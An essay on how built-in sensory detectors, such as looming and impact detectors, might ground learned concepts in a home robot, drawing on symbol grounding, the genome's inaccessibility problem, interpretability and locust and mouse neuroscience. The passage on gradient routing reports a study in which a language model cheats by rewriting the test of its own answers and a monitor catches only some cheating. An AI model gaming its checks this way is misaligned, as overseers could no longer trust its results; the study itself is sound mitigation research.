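# Built-in sensory detectors as a basis for learned concepts in artificial agents

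## Symbols, grounding and what "innate" means for a machine

A sensory detector is a fixed computation on raw sensory input that fires when a simple pattern is present, such as a shape that swells rapidly in the image or a sudden loud sound. Animals have circuits of this kind from birth, and engineers can build them into machines. An artificial agent that learns also acquires concepts of its own, which are internal states that come to stand for things like doors, people or falling objects. Its designer does not write these concepts and cannot know in advance how the agent will store them. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy have asked how learned concepts connect to the world and to sensible behaviour, and whether built-in detectors could supply part of that connection. Much of this discussion goes back to the symbol grounding problem. In this literature, a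 symbol may be a word, a token in a computer program or a learned concept, and its grounding is whatever connects it to the thing it stands for, other than more symbols.

### Harnad's dictionary and his three layers

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), gave the problem its standard form. Harnad criticized the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that are combined and recombined under explicit rules based only on their shape. An observer can consistently interpret the whole system, for example as a set of statements about objects, but the rules don't depend on that interpretation. The meaning is in the observer's head, just as the meaning of a book is in its readers' heads.

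Harnad illustrated this with the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more characters. He thought this would be difficult, though perhaps not hopeless, for an adult learning a second language, because code-breakers have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and a purely symbolic program is in much the same position. A bigger dictionary, or even the whole of Chinese literature, would not help because it would only add more symbols.

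Defenders of the symbolic view replied that it was enough to connect the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that this assumes the hard part is already solved. A camera delivers patterns of light, and something still has to identify the horses in them.

His own proposal begins with the difference between telling things apart and identifying them. A system can judge how much two inputs differ by laying one *iconic representation* over another and measuring the mismatch. These representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organ. They are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The outline of a horse, for example, can change by small steps into that of a mule. To give every horse the same name, the system has to reduce the copies to the features that reliably separate horses from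 whatever it might confuse with them. A detector for those features outputs a *categorical representation*.

Names attached to categories are only labels until the system can combine them into statements about category membership, at which point they become *symbolic representations*. A system that can already recognise horses and stripes by sight can form "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new symbol inherits its grounding from those two. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from that description alone.

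Harnad did not require an agent to learn every feature detector. He wrote that some categorical representations may be innate, but that evolution could hardly anticipate all the categories an animal would need, so experience has to supply most of them. Later critics have disputed whether a solution to the symbol grounding problem may use built-in meaning at all. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do the learning. It would receive the iconic copies together with feedback indicating their names, and adjust its weights until it sorted them correctly. An experimenter can supply the names in a laboratory, but an agent on its own in a home needs another source, and a built-in detector is one candidate.

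Such a source could be fairly crude. In a footnote, Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, then discover that fool's gold is also shiny and yellow and have to find better features. The old features were still close enough to ground the word at first, and in Harnad's view a concept can survive the loss of the features that first grounded it.

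He also thought that grounding was, strictly, a problem only for models of the mind. If a program does its job on symbols alone, the symbols need not mean anything to it. But he suspected that robots and machine vision would work better with grounded symbols, and an agent that has to act among heavy objects is the sort of case he had in mind.

### Two questions that share one word

"Grounding" has since picked up other uses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds of grounding: the link from a representation to a thing in the world, its link to sensory and motor representations, its links to other words, the common ground that speakers establish in conversation, and the link from an expression to facts in a database. They argue that Harnad's problem concerns the first, which they call referential grounding. *Intelligence Requires Grounding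 But Not Embodiment* (2026) uses a similar notion, in which symbols gain meaning through consistent, causal ties to referents in an external reality, and adds that the agent doesn't need a physical body.

The first question about a learned concept is what it refers to. Researchers still disagree about the answer for large language models, the text-trained networks behind current chatbots. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of these models can achieve reference, particularly after training on human feedback. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by operating on text that people have already grounded. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) considers a more hopeful idea, that concepts are arranged similarly enough in language models and human minds to solve the grounding problem.

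The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, uses Harnad's phrase for a different question, namely how a fixed circuit can come to respond to a learned concept. In his example, an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. You understand the remark through patterns of brain activity you learned during your life, yet on his account it triggers an innate reaction in circuitry that the genome laid down before those patterns existed. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) starts from the same puzzle. In the forum version of that work, he describes the brain's learned contents as a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", some of which must somehow trigger the right instinct.

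What a concept refers to is a separate question from whether it triggers the right innate reaction. A concept might refer precisely to falling objects without being connected to the circuit that makes the agent step back, and that circuit might respond reliably to the right internal state even if philosophers still disagree about what the state refers to. Byrnes requires only that the innate circuits ground a concept well enough to determine which reaction it should evoke. Both questions recur below, and much confusion comes from treating evidence on one as if it settled the other.

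### A home robot and a heavy pot

A home robot might have a camera, a microphone, and force sensors in its arms and base, along with two detectors built in by its manufacturer. One uses the camera image to detect *looming*, the accelerating growth of an object's image as the object approaches on a collision course. The other uses the microphone and force sensors to detect *high-energy events*, which deliver a lot of physical energy in a short time, such as a crash, a blast or a hard blow. The robot has to learn about the rest of the household for itself, and a useful concept to learn would be "something heavy is about to fall".

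Suppose a cast-iron pot stands half over the edge of a shelf. Neither the looming detector nor the loud-noise detector fires, because the pot is still and silent. If the pot drops towards the camera, the looming detector fires with perhaps a fraction of a second to spare. The noise detector fires when the pot hits the floor, too late to help with that pot. The concept the robot needs applies before either detector fires, and it involves weight, support and balance, which neither detector registers. The detectors also fire on many harmless things, such as a child running up for a hug or a door slamming. Both may miss a pot that slides off the far side of the shelf into a basket of laundry.

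In Harnad's terms, the camera frames are icons. From them the robot might learn a categorical representation of objects that stick out over an edge, and it might learn "heavy" from the strain on its force sensors when it lifts things. It could then combine these into "about to fall", much as Harnad constructs "zebra". The question of reference is what would make the resulting internal state stand for heavy objects in precarious positions rather than for kitchen shelves, where most such objects are. The question of response is how a fixed circuit that halts the arm and backs the robot away could come to respond to that state, when the manufacturer finished the circuit before the state existed.

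A detector's output can affect the robot's behaviour in several ways. It can trigger a reaction directly. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) cites a mouse brainstem circuit that detects incoming birds and connects straight to another that makes the mouse run. The output can also feed into the *reward*, a number that rates how well things are going and that the learning algorithm adjusts behaviour to increase. Or it can correct a learned prediction afterwards by supplying the value that should have been predicted. A reward of minus one after a crash shows that something went wrong, but not which action or object was to blame. A correction is more specific because it gives the learner the right output for that moment.

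### What counts as built in

Philosophers disagree about what "innate" means even when the word applies only to people. Peter Carruthers reviews the main proposals in *Innateness in Mind*. Paul Griffiths argued for dropping the word because it conflates three properties that do not always occur together: developing in the same way across many environments, being shared by every member of the species, and being an evolutionary adaptation. Richard Samuels proposed that innate mental traits are those that arise in normal development and have no psychological explanation, but this definition still requires an account of what is normal. Carruthers favors a simpler view that he credits to Ritchie, on which "innate" means "not learned" and learning is any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules.

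For a machine, a slightly narrower definition is useful. A component is innate, or built-in, if someone fixed it before the agent began learning and the agent's learning does not alter it. Carruthers would not accept the second condition for people, since he warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable". Bitter tastes, for example, are innately unpleasant, yet many people come to enjoy them. But an engineer can lock a component in a way that evolution perhaps cannot. Being able to lock a detector is also much of the reason to build it in, because a detector that the learner could rewrite would be a poor check on what it learns.

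The definition is harder to apply if the manufacturer, instead of writing down a formula for looming, trains a small neural network on thousands of clips of approaching objects, freezes the weights and installs the same copy in every robot. On Ritchie's account this detector looks learned, since the training extracted information from input by rules. But natural selection might also count as learning on so broad a definition, and then an animal's looming circuit would not be innate either. The detector works when the owner first switches the robot on, and the robot's later experience does not change it. It is therefore innate to the robot, even though it was learned at the factory. It also meets all three of Griffiths's criteria, if a product line stands in for a species and a designer for evolution.

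An innate detector can still be unreliable. An engineer can read a formula but has to test a network, and this network may have learned to rely on an incidental feature of the factory clips, such as bright studio lighting, and fail in a dim hallway. In either case, the manufacturer knows which line carries the looming signal because it put the line there, so a fixed circuit can use the detector from the first day. The manufacturer has no such knowledge about the robot's learned concepts.

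Research systems already contain frozen components with this history. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), artificial agents learn word labels on top of DINOv2-small, an existing vision model whose weights stay frozen. The paper claims that the labels become usable over an existing visual representation, and it expressly does not claim that the agents acquire perception from scratch. The vision model is innate to those agents by the definition above, but it is not a detector, because it arranges images in general rather than firing for one simple pattern. How well an agent grounds a label depends on how the teaching fits that arrangement. The model is better called a *sensory prior*, meaning built-in structure that favours some interpretations of, or reactions to, raw sensory input. A detector is a narrow kind of sensory prior.

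Some built-in parts also adjust themselves. Byrnes describes the superior colliculus, a brainstem region that keeps visual, auditory and eye-movement maps aligned and corrects itself when an animal wears prism glasses. He guesses that the mechanism might have about eight adjustable numbers. A robot whose loudness threshold rises in a noisy flat would adjust in a similar way. Because the threshold follows a rule the manufacturer wrote and is not changed by the robot's learning, it seems fair to still call the detector innate. Byrnes allows that there is a grey area, at least in principle, between such adjustments and real learning.

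*Learning from scratch* lies well beyond that grey area. Byrnes uses the term for systems whose outputs are no better than chance at first and become useful only through learning. A neural network that starts from random weights is the standard example. He compares it to a flash drive, which is empty until somebody stores something on it. He hypothesizes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the brainstem and hypothalamus do not, though he is not really sure how mainstream this view is. The home robot is designed with the same division, between a large network that starts from random weights and two detectors that do not.

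The large network is still not a blank slate, because someone has to choose its learning algorithm, wiring and learning rates, and those choices make some patterns easier to learn than others. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, point out that no party to the debate about human minds believes in a true blank slate, because a mind with no innate structure could not learn anything. The parties disagree about whether the innate structure consists of a few general-purpose learning systems or also includes many specialised ones. Laurence and Margolis cite the psychologists Rogers and McClelland, who argue that general mechanisms can account for most human conceptual knowledge but still accept a few built-in tendencies, such as withdrawing from strong stimuli. A high-energy detector that makes a robot pull back its arm requires little more innate structure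 than that.

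## Why a fixed circuit cannot simply be wired to a learned concept

The manufacturer of the home robot cannot simply wire the concept "something heavy is about to fall" to the circuit that backs the robot away, because the concept does not exist when the robot leaves the factory. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the human genome has the same problem with the brain. It is difficult to specify in advance where and how a learner will store a given concept, a problem known as *information inaccessibility*.

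### Turner's argument about death and trees

Nearly everyone fears death, and the fear plainly helps people survive, so it is tempting to suppose that the genes install it. To do so directly, Turner argued, they would have to build a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise. His argument that they cannot has four steps:

1. The concept of death is part of a person's learned model of the world, which is probably in the cortex.
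2. The cortex probably learns from scratch, so the concept will not form at a predictable place or in a predictable code.
3. The genome specifies its circuits before this learning happens, and a circuit can read a concept only if it connects to the right neurons and responds to the right pattern in them.
4. The genome therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death, and the fear must come about in some other way.

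Turner drew the same conclusion about circuits that would detect whether you are thinking about your family, or whether someone is scamming you or has higher status than you. He accepted that the genome helps shape every concept an adult has, much as an engineer shapes a trained network by choosing the training algorithm and data, but this influence gives neither the genome nor the engineer access to a particular learned concept. He also treated learning from scratch as sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary, since a cortex with some initial structure could still represent "death" in a place that the genome does not specify.

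Turner gives the example of an AI system that values trees. An engineer might write a goal that queries the system's world model and counts the trees it represents as real. Even on Turner's generous assumption that the system will learn a concept of "tree" much like ours, the engineer does not know before training which circuits will encode it or how, and so cannot write the query.

A symmetry in ordinary artificial networks supports the second step. Suppose a layer has *n* hidden units whose starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the layer has *n*! equivalent arrangements. For a thousand units, that number has more than 2,500 digits. Standard training rules treat all the units alike, so if exactly one of the thousand ends up responding to trees,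 each is equally likely to be that one. A wire connected to unit 412 before training therefore has a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the concept is spread across many units, as often happens, a single wire will not work.

### The inaccessibility trilemma

Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true: the genome overcame the problem of information inaccessibility, it overcame the problem in a way that engineers cannot copy for AI, or it cannot directly address the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts. He called this the inaccessibility trilemma and favoured the last option.

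He thought that either the first or the last possibility would be enormously important for AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. If the genome can reach learned concepts by a method that engineers can copy, they should copy it. If it cannot, then people came to care about their families and fear death through fairly simple built-in circuitry and learning, and engineers might shape an AI's values in a similar way without reading its world model.

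The trilemma depends on what counts as addressing a concept "directly", and several readers objected that Turner had left this vague. One suggested avoiding the word by looking for a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would show that the genome has fine control over that concept, even if indirectly. It would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects, though, and an engineer would still need to know how the gene produced this effect to make use of the finding.

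### Byrnes's version of the problem

Turner doubts that specific concepts have innate circuits attached to them. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, is quite sure that at least one specific social drive is innate, the desire to feel liked and admired. He meets the same obstacle when he asks how that drive could work. He thinks it is innate partly because it doesn't track practical benefit. He would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same of an obscure bureaucrat, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. He concludes that the drive must have a dedicated circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, comparable to a known group of hypothalamic neurons that responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the search for food, and reducing growth and fertility.

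That circuit has to respond to facts about who admires whom, which exist only among the unlabelled contents of the learned world model. He considers two quick answers. The first, that the genome wires the relevant neurons to the circuit, fails for Turner's reason. The second, that a learning algorithm finds the connection during the person's lifetime, is more promising but leaves out the hard part.

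Suppose the algorithm learns a function *f* that takes the state of the world model, *x*, and outputs a signal for the fixed circuit. It adjusts *f* to reduce the error between *f*(*x*) and a target value *y*. The brain has plenty of data for *x*, but *y* has to be high when someone admires you and low when someone thinks you are stupid, and something has to compute it before the brain has made the connection. In the robot's case, *y* would be high whenever a heavy object is about to fall, and a manufacturer who could already compute that would not need the learned concept. Learning *f* therefore still requires a source for the training signal. Jacob Cannell's answer to Turner, which he calls proxy matching, is that a crude built-in detector can supply it.

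Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, gave Patel a similar account in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He imagined how embarrassed he would be if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. LeCun, podcasts and the theory played no part in human evolution, yet the neurons that represent LeCun being annoyed must somehow connect to an innate shame response.

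Byrnes admits that a reader could take this problem as a reason to reject learning from scratch, though he does not. If the cortex came with labelled concepts, finding them would not be a puzzle. Both versions of the problem therefore depend on the claim that the cortex begins without meaningful contents.

### What remains within a fixed circuit's reach

Neither Turner nor Byrnes thinks the obstacle applies to raw sensory input. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so Turner accepts that the genome could specify a hard-wired detector for cute faces that connects to them and triggers a reward. Byrnes likewise assumes that the brainstem has built-in heuristics that use sight, sound and smell to indicate that an adult human is probably nearby. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made the same distinction on the Dwarkesh Podcast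 in November 2025. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make us want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal with its own sensor, but mysterious how it made us care about social standing, which has no sensor and which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information.

A detector on a raw channel can sometimes closely approximate an abstract concept. One of Turner's readers suggested that the genome could build a face detector and a memory for whichever face a child sees most often in its early years. In most families this would pick out a parent, and in others an adoptive parent or a nanny. The mechanism would work without locating the concept "family" in the child's world model.

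### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner's argument started too late in evolutionary history. Long before the cortex evolved, organisms regulated their bodies, grew into reliable shapes, looked for food and avoided danger, and many still do so without any neurons. By the time brains with powerful learning appeared, the genome already encoded circuits that specified most of the states an animal needs to reach. On his account, the genome connected the new learning machinery to these older circuits through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state, so it did not have to search a new world model for "food" or "danger".

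The learner's task then includes predicting signals such as hunger or a racing heart, so a model that predicts them well is connected to them from the start. In Kulveit's example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the older bodily circuits for fear and fighting. Turner agreed that his essay should have dealt with the older circuitry, but asked whether anyone knows that the genome reaches abstract concepts this way.

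The objection does show that "raw sensory input" is too narrow a description of what a fixed circuit can use. Hunger is the output of a complicated bodily computation, but it still arrives on a line whose position the genome fixes. The robot also has such lines, for battery charge, motor temperature and joint strain, and a manufacturer could specify goals in terms of these signals. But in Kulveit's account, as in Turner's, the learned concept has no predictable location. Thinking of the armed stranger produces fear because the brain has learned to predict the bodily state from the thought, so the bodily state served as the training signal *y*. This seems to me to answer Byrnes's question more than it refutes Turner's argument.

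### Whether concepts settle in predictable places

If every brain learned from the same world with the same algorithm, "person" might always form at the same spot relative to other areas, and a circuit could be wired to that spot. Turner rejected this idea because of people born blind. He argued that their cortex develops very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual spot would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. Sutskever raised the same possibility on the podcast, comparing it to GPS coordinates in the brain, but rejected it because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. This is evidence against fixed coordinates, but less clearly against a fixed position relative to neighbouring regions.

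The evidence on blindness is less favourable to Turner than he assumed. In their review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that when blind people hear stimuli representing faces, tools or scenes, the pattern of activity across the visual cortex closely resembles that of sighted people. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people blind from early life to recognise schematic faces that a device had turned into sounds. The sounds preferentially activated the left fusiform face area, which responds to faces in sighted people.

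Thinking about other people also seems to stay in much the same place in the brain without sight. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) pooled 17 brain-imaging experiments with 212 early blind participants and found that social tasks consistently activated parts of the network that sighted people use when they watch others act, although the activity was shifted towards the left hemisphere. But some areas do change function. Xiao and colleagues also describe visual areas that take on spoken language, arithmetic and executive control in people born blind.

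The location of a brain region can be predictable even when the concept it learns is not. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, describe raising macaques for a year with masked carers so that the monkeys never saw a face. The monkeys developed patches of cortex for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but none for faces, and they preferred to look at hands. Other young monkeys, trained to tell human symbols apart, developed patches for those symbols in consistent places, although monkeys have no evolutionary history of reading. Arcaro and Livingstone explain this by an inborn map of visual space, in which the part that serves central vision favours small, curved features. Experience then determines what each part of the map specialises in.

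A gene could perhaps direct a connection to the part of the brain that usually comes to represent faces. The connection would reach hundreds of thousands of neurons, whose responses would depend on the animal's upbringing. Similarly, a connection to a region that is active during thoughts about other people might signal that such a thought is occurring, but not that an acquaintance thinks you are stupid. The genome may therefore have some coarse access to learned content, which weakens the second step of Turner's argument but does not supply the detector he says is impossible. An ordinary artificial network with randomly initialised, interchangeable units lacks even this coarse layout unless an engineer builds one in.

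### Finding the concept after training

One reply to Turner proposed a way to connect a circuit to a learned concept without knowing in advance where the brain would store it. The genome might encode the equivalent of a few pictures of trees, and once the brain had learned, the circuit would connect to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. The pictures would only have to indicate the concept roughly, because the brain would already have learned its boundaries. The same reply proposed identifying death by its relations to other concepts, as the thing that follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner answered that many of those concepts are also inaccessible to the genome, and that such schemes tend to sound plausible but fail when tried.

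It is hard to see how a brain would run such a search over its own neurons, but an engineer can do it easily. She can stop the robot after a month, play it a hundred clips of pots on the edges of shelves and a hundred of pots standing safely, and record the activity of every unit. She then subtracts the average activity for one set from the average for the other, which gives a direction in the network's activity. This is a basic method of *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A fixed circuit can then measure how far the current state lies along that direction.

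The clips limit what the method can find: if most of the precarious pots were in kitchens, the direction may represent kitchens. The method also requires someone who can already sort the examples, and it cannot find a concept that the network has not learned. Even when a direction is found, it can fall short in use. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They compared a language model's internal activity in attempts that cheated and attempts that did not, then added the resulting direction to the model's activity during further training. This was meant to stop the model from learning to cheat by itself. When they later removed the direction, the model still cheated, though less than one trained without it.

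That result doesn't show whether the concept had moved. The researchers computed the direction only once, before the further training began, so the remaining cheating could mean either that the model's representation drifted or that the direction missed part of it from the start. There is no general reason to expect a concept to stay where the engineer found it, because training adjusts weights to improve performance and usually doesn't reward the network for keeping "about to fall" in the same place. She could freeze the part of the network that holds the concept, as *Lexical Consensus* does with its vision model, but then the robot could not refine the concept. She could also repeat the search after every round of learning, but that is less practical for a robot that learns continuously in someone's home than for one in a laboratory.

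### Choosing the address in advance

Engineers can also decide beforehand where a network will learn something, an option Turner did not consider in 2022. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to do this. Training normally computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that gradient by numbers chosen for the example, usually one or zero. If the numbers are zero everywhere outside a chosen region, the example can change only the weights inside that region.

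At various points in 2022, Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought at 3 to 8 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing. He said it now seemed possible that the genome does something similar in the cortex, but stressed that nobody knows whether it does.

He is also a co-author of the study by Ward and colleagues, which offers some of the best evidence that the method works in language models. The researchers added two sets of new neurons to an existing model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test of its own answer. An automatic monitor could detect only one of three ways of cheating. Whenever it flagged an attempt, the update was routed so that it could change only one designated set of the new neurons. The trained model cheated in up to 38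 per cent of attempts with both sets switched on, but cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero when the designated set was switched off. When the researchers trained the model without the routing and switched off the same set, it still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts, so the routing accounts for much of the difference.

The experiment located a behavioral tendency, which is not quite the same as a concept. The underlying model had already learned from text, and whatever it had learned about cheating may have remained in its frozen weights. Routing can also slow learning when a network is trained from scratch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested the 2024 version while training language models to keep knowledge of biology in a removable part. By the end of training, that version performed only about as well as a model trained on loosely filtered data did a fifth of the way through,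 though the paper's own variant did better.

With routing, the manufacturer could reserve a block of the robot's network for "about to fall" and solder the wire to it at the factory. The robot would then need a way to recognise which experiences to send there from its first day in the house, before it has the concept.

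## What the detectors compute: approaching objects, loud sounds and impacts

Each of the home robot's two built-in detectors turns a stream of sensor readings into one or two numbers and compares them with a threshold. The mathematics of the looming detector is better understood, partly because biologists have found a single locust neuron whose activity follows a short formula.

### The growing image of a ball

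Suppose a ball of radius *l* flies straight at the camera at a constant speed *v* and will arrive after a time *t*. Its distance is then *vt*, and it fills an angle

θ = 2 arctan(*l* / (*vt*)).

This is exact for a flat disc facing the camera, and close enough for a ball until it is very near. The angle grows at the rate

θ′ = 2(*l*/*v*) / (*t*² + (*l*/*v*)²).

Both formulas depend on size and speed only through the ratio *l*/*v*, which has units of time. A larger object that approaches proportionally faster therefore casts the same growing image. *Predator versus Prey*, a study of how locusts respond to attacking birds, used this to imitate a kite. A disc 8 centimetres across could stand in for a kite's body 13.6 centimetres across flying 1.7 times as fast.

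While the angle is small, the arctangent of a number is almost equal to the number, so θ is roughly 2*l*/(*vt*) and θ′ is roughly 2*l*/(*vt*²). Dividing θ by θ′ cancels *l* and *v* and leaves *t*. The robot can therefore use this ratio, known as *tau*, to estimate the time to impact from the image alone, without knowing the object's size or distance.

For a ball with a radius of 0.1 metres travelling at 5 metres per second, *l*/*v* is 20 milliseconds and the formulas give these values:

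| Time to impact | Distance | Angle θ | Growth θ′ | Estimate θ/θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 2 m | 5.7° | 14°/s | 0.401 s |
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 11.4° | 57°/s | 0.201 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 m | 22.6° | 220°/s | 0.103 s |
| 0.05 s | 0.25 m | 43.6° | 790°/s | 0.055 s |
| 0.02 s | 0.1 m | 90° | 2,865°/s | 0.031 s |

The estimate is accurate to within 3 per cent a tenth of a second before impact. It then becomes less accurate because the angle is no longer small, but by then the robot can do very little. For this ball, the estimate never falls below about 28 milliseconds.

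Noise early in the approach matters more, because θ′ is then close to zero and small errors in it cause large swings in the ratio (Keil and López-Moliner, 2012, *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species*). With a camera that takes 30 frames per second and has pixels a tenth of a degree wide, the ball's image grows by only a fifth of a pixel per frame two seconds before impact. At 0.4 seconds it grows by about five pixels per frame, so a one-pixel error still changes the estimate by around 20 per cent. Keil and López-Moliner stabilise the ratio by adding a constant to the denominator. The modified ratio no longer gives the time to impact directly, but it peaks before impact and suppresses noise better.

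Tau is also accurate only at constant speed, and a falling pot accelerates. Suppose a pot drops from 1.5 metres above an upward-facing camera. Once it has fallen half a metre, it is moving at 3.1 metres per second with one metre to go. Tau is then 0.32 seconds, but the pot will arrive in 0.23, so a robot relying on tau would have dangerously less time to react than it expected. A robot with a depth sensor could measure the distance and speed directly and correct for gravity. People do not rely on tau alone either. According to Keil and López-Moliner, they also use the changing difference between their two eyes' views, particularly for small objects and late in an approach, and an object's size if they know it.

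### A locust neuron that peaks before impact

Each side of a locust's visual system contains a large neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, that fires vigorously when an object approaches on a collision course. It passes each impulse to a second neuron, which leads to the circuits for jumping and flight. Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, recorded from this second neuron in 34 locusts while a screen showed dark squares that appeared to approach one eye. The simulated squares were 12 to 28 centimetres wide and moved at 2 to 10 metres per second.

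The firing rate climbed during each approach, peaked and then fell. When Gabbiani and colleagues plotted how long before the collision the peak came against *l*/*v*, the points lay on a straight line:

time from peak to collision = α(*l*/*v*) − δ.

For one well-studied neuron, the slope α was 4.7 and the delay δ was 27 milliseconds. Geometrically, these values mean that the peak always came 27 milliseconds after the square's image reached a critical angle of 24 degrees, whatever the square's size or speed. Across 15 locusts, the critical angle ranged from 15 to 40 degrees and the delay from 15 to 35 milliseconds. Large changes in brightness, contrast and body temperature had little effect on the angle.

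*Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron*, an earlier paper from 1995, had already described the response as a product of two terms. Leaving out the delay, the model is

response = θ′ · exp(−αθ),

with θ in radians. Moving edges excite the neuron, which accounts for the first term, while a separate set of inputs inhibits it more strongly as the image gets larger. Far away, θ is small, the exponential is close to one, and the response follows the growth rate. Near impact, the exponential shrinks faster than θ′ grows. The product is greatest where θ″, the rate at which θ′ itself increases, equals αθ′². Substituting the formula for θ′ gives *t* = α*l*/*v*, which is the straight line that Gabbiani and colleagues measured. The angle at that moment is 2 arctan(1/α), or 24 degrees when α is 4.7.

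For the ball in the table, the formula reaches a quarter of its maximum 0.4 seconds before impact and peaks 94 milliseconds before impact, when the ball is 47 centimetres away. After the 27-millisecond delay, the neuron's firing would peak 67 milliseconds before impact. For small or fast objects, the peak can come after the collision. This happens when *l*/*v* is below about 5.7 milliseconds, as it is for a ball with a radius under 3 centimetres at the same speed. Gabbiani and colleagues saw peaks at or after the expected collision for the smallest ratios. An escape circuit could still act earlier, since the neuron usually starts to fire before the image is 10 degrees wide.

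How the neuron multiplies is less certain. In *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties*, Keil (2015) discusses the proposal that it adds logarithms and then takes the exponential of the sum, but the conversion others had measured looks more like a cube. He shows that pooling many noisy inputs, each with its own threshold, could reproduce much of the neuron's behaviour. Fruit flies use a related scheme. According to *Responses of a locust visual interneuron*, their "giant fibre" neuron adds one input for an object's speed to another for its size, and the sum triggers the escape. An engineer can compute the formula directly, but the choice of output affects the circuit that reads it, because tau gives a time while the locust formula gives a burst that is strongest near a certain image size. Some pigeon neurons signal the time remaining, according to *Seeing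 what is coming* (1999).

A growing image is not enough to show that an object is on a collision course. The image of an object that will pass to one side also grows, but it slides across the view at the same time. *Two identified looming detectors in the locust* used a simulation to study how neighbouring cells inhibit one another, and found that the inhibition was strongest at the start of sideways movement. When the animal itself moves, everything in view moves at once. Movement of the whole scene inhibits the locust neuron, which prevents many false alarms but can also make a real approach harder to detect. *Background visual motion affects responses of an insect motion‐sensitive neuron* examines this problem, which the robot will face whenever it drives across a room.

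### How much of the response animals have to learn

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a small shelter in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared directly overhead. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second and stayed that size for another quarter, and the sequence repeated 15 times. None of the ten mice had seen the display before. Most ran for the shelter, three of them within 250 milliseconds, and the rest froze.

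Other displays had much less effect. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, a disc that darkened without changing size, or the black disc when it appeared beneath the floor. In another test, mice fled within a second only when the disc grew at 35 degrees per second, although a disc growing ten times faster caused some slower escapes. The image of the ball in the table would reach 35 degrees per second about a quarter of a second before impact. Moving patterns around the disc made mice less likely to flee quickly.

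The mouse's detector is therefore narrow, and part of it lies very early in the visual system. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a cell type in the mouse's eye that responds robustly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. The mouse's reaction is less fixed than the detection. Mice that Yilmaz and Meister tested at Harvard always fled, whereas some of those tested at Caltech froze, which they attribute to differences in housing conditions. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped in 75 per cent of trials when the disc loomed overhead but in only 53 per cent when it loomed from the side, and the typical delay before escape rose from 0.45 to 1.79 seconds.

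Yilmaz and Meister's result shows that a mouse doesn't need to be attacked from above before it treats an expanding shadow as dangerous. Because they used adult mice with normal sight, it doesn't show whether the visual circuits need some other experience. Younger mice respond differently. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, which had opened their eyes only a few days before, did not run from the disc, though four froze. Mice of that age still moved so slowly that they may have been unable to run, so running could appear later because of growth, learning or both.

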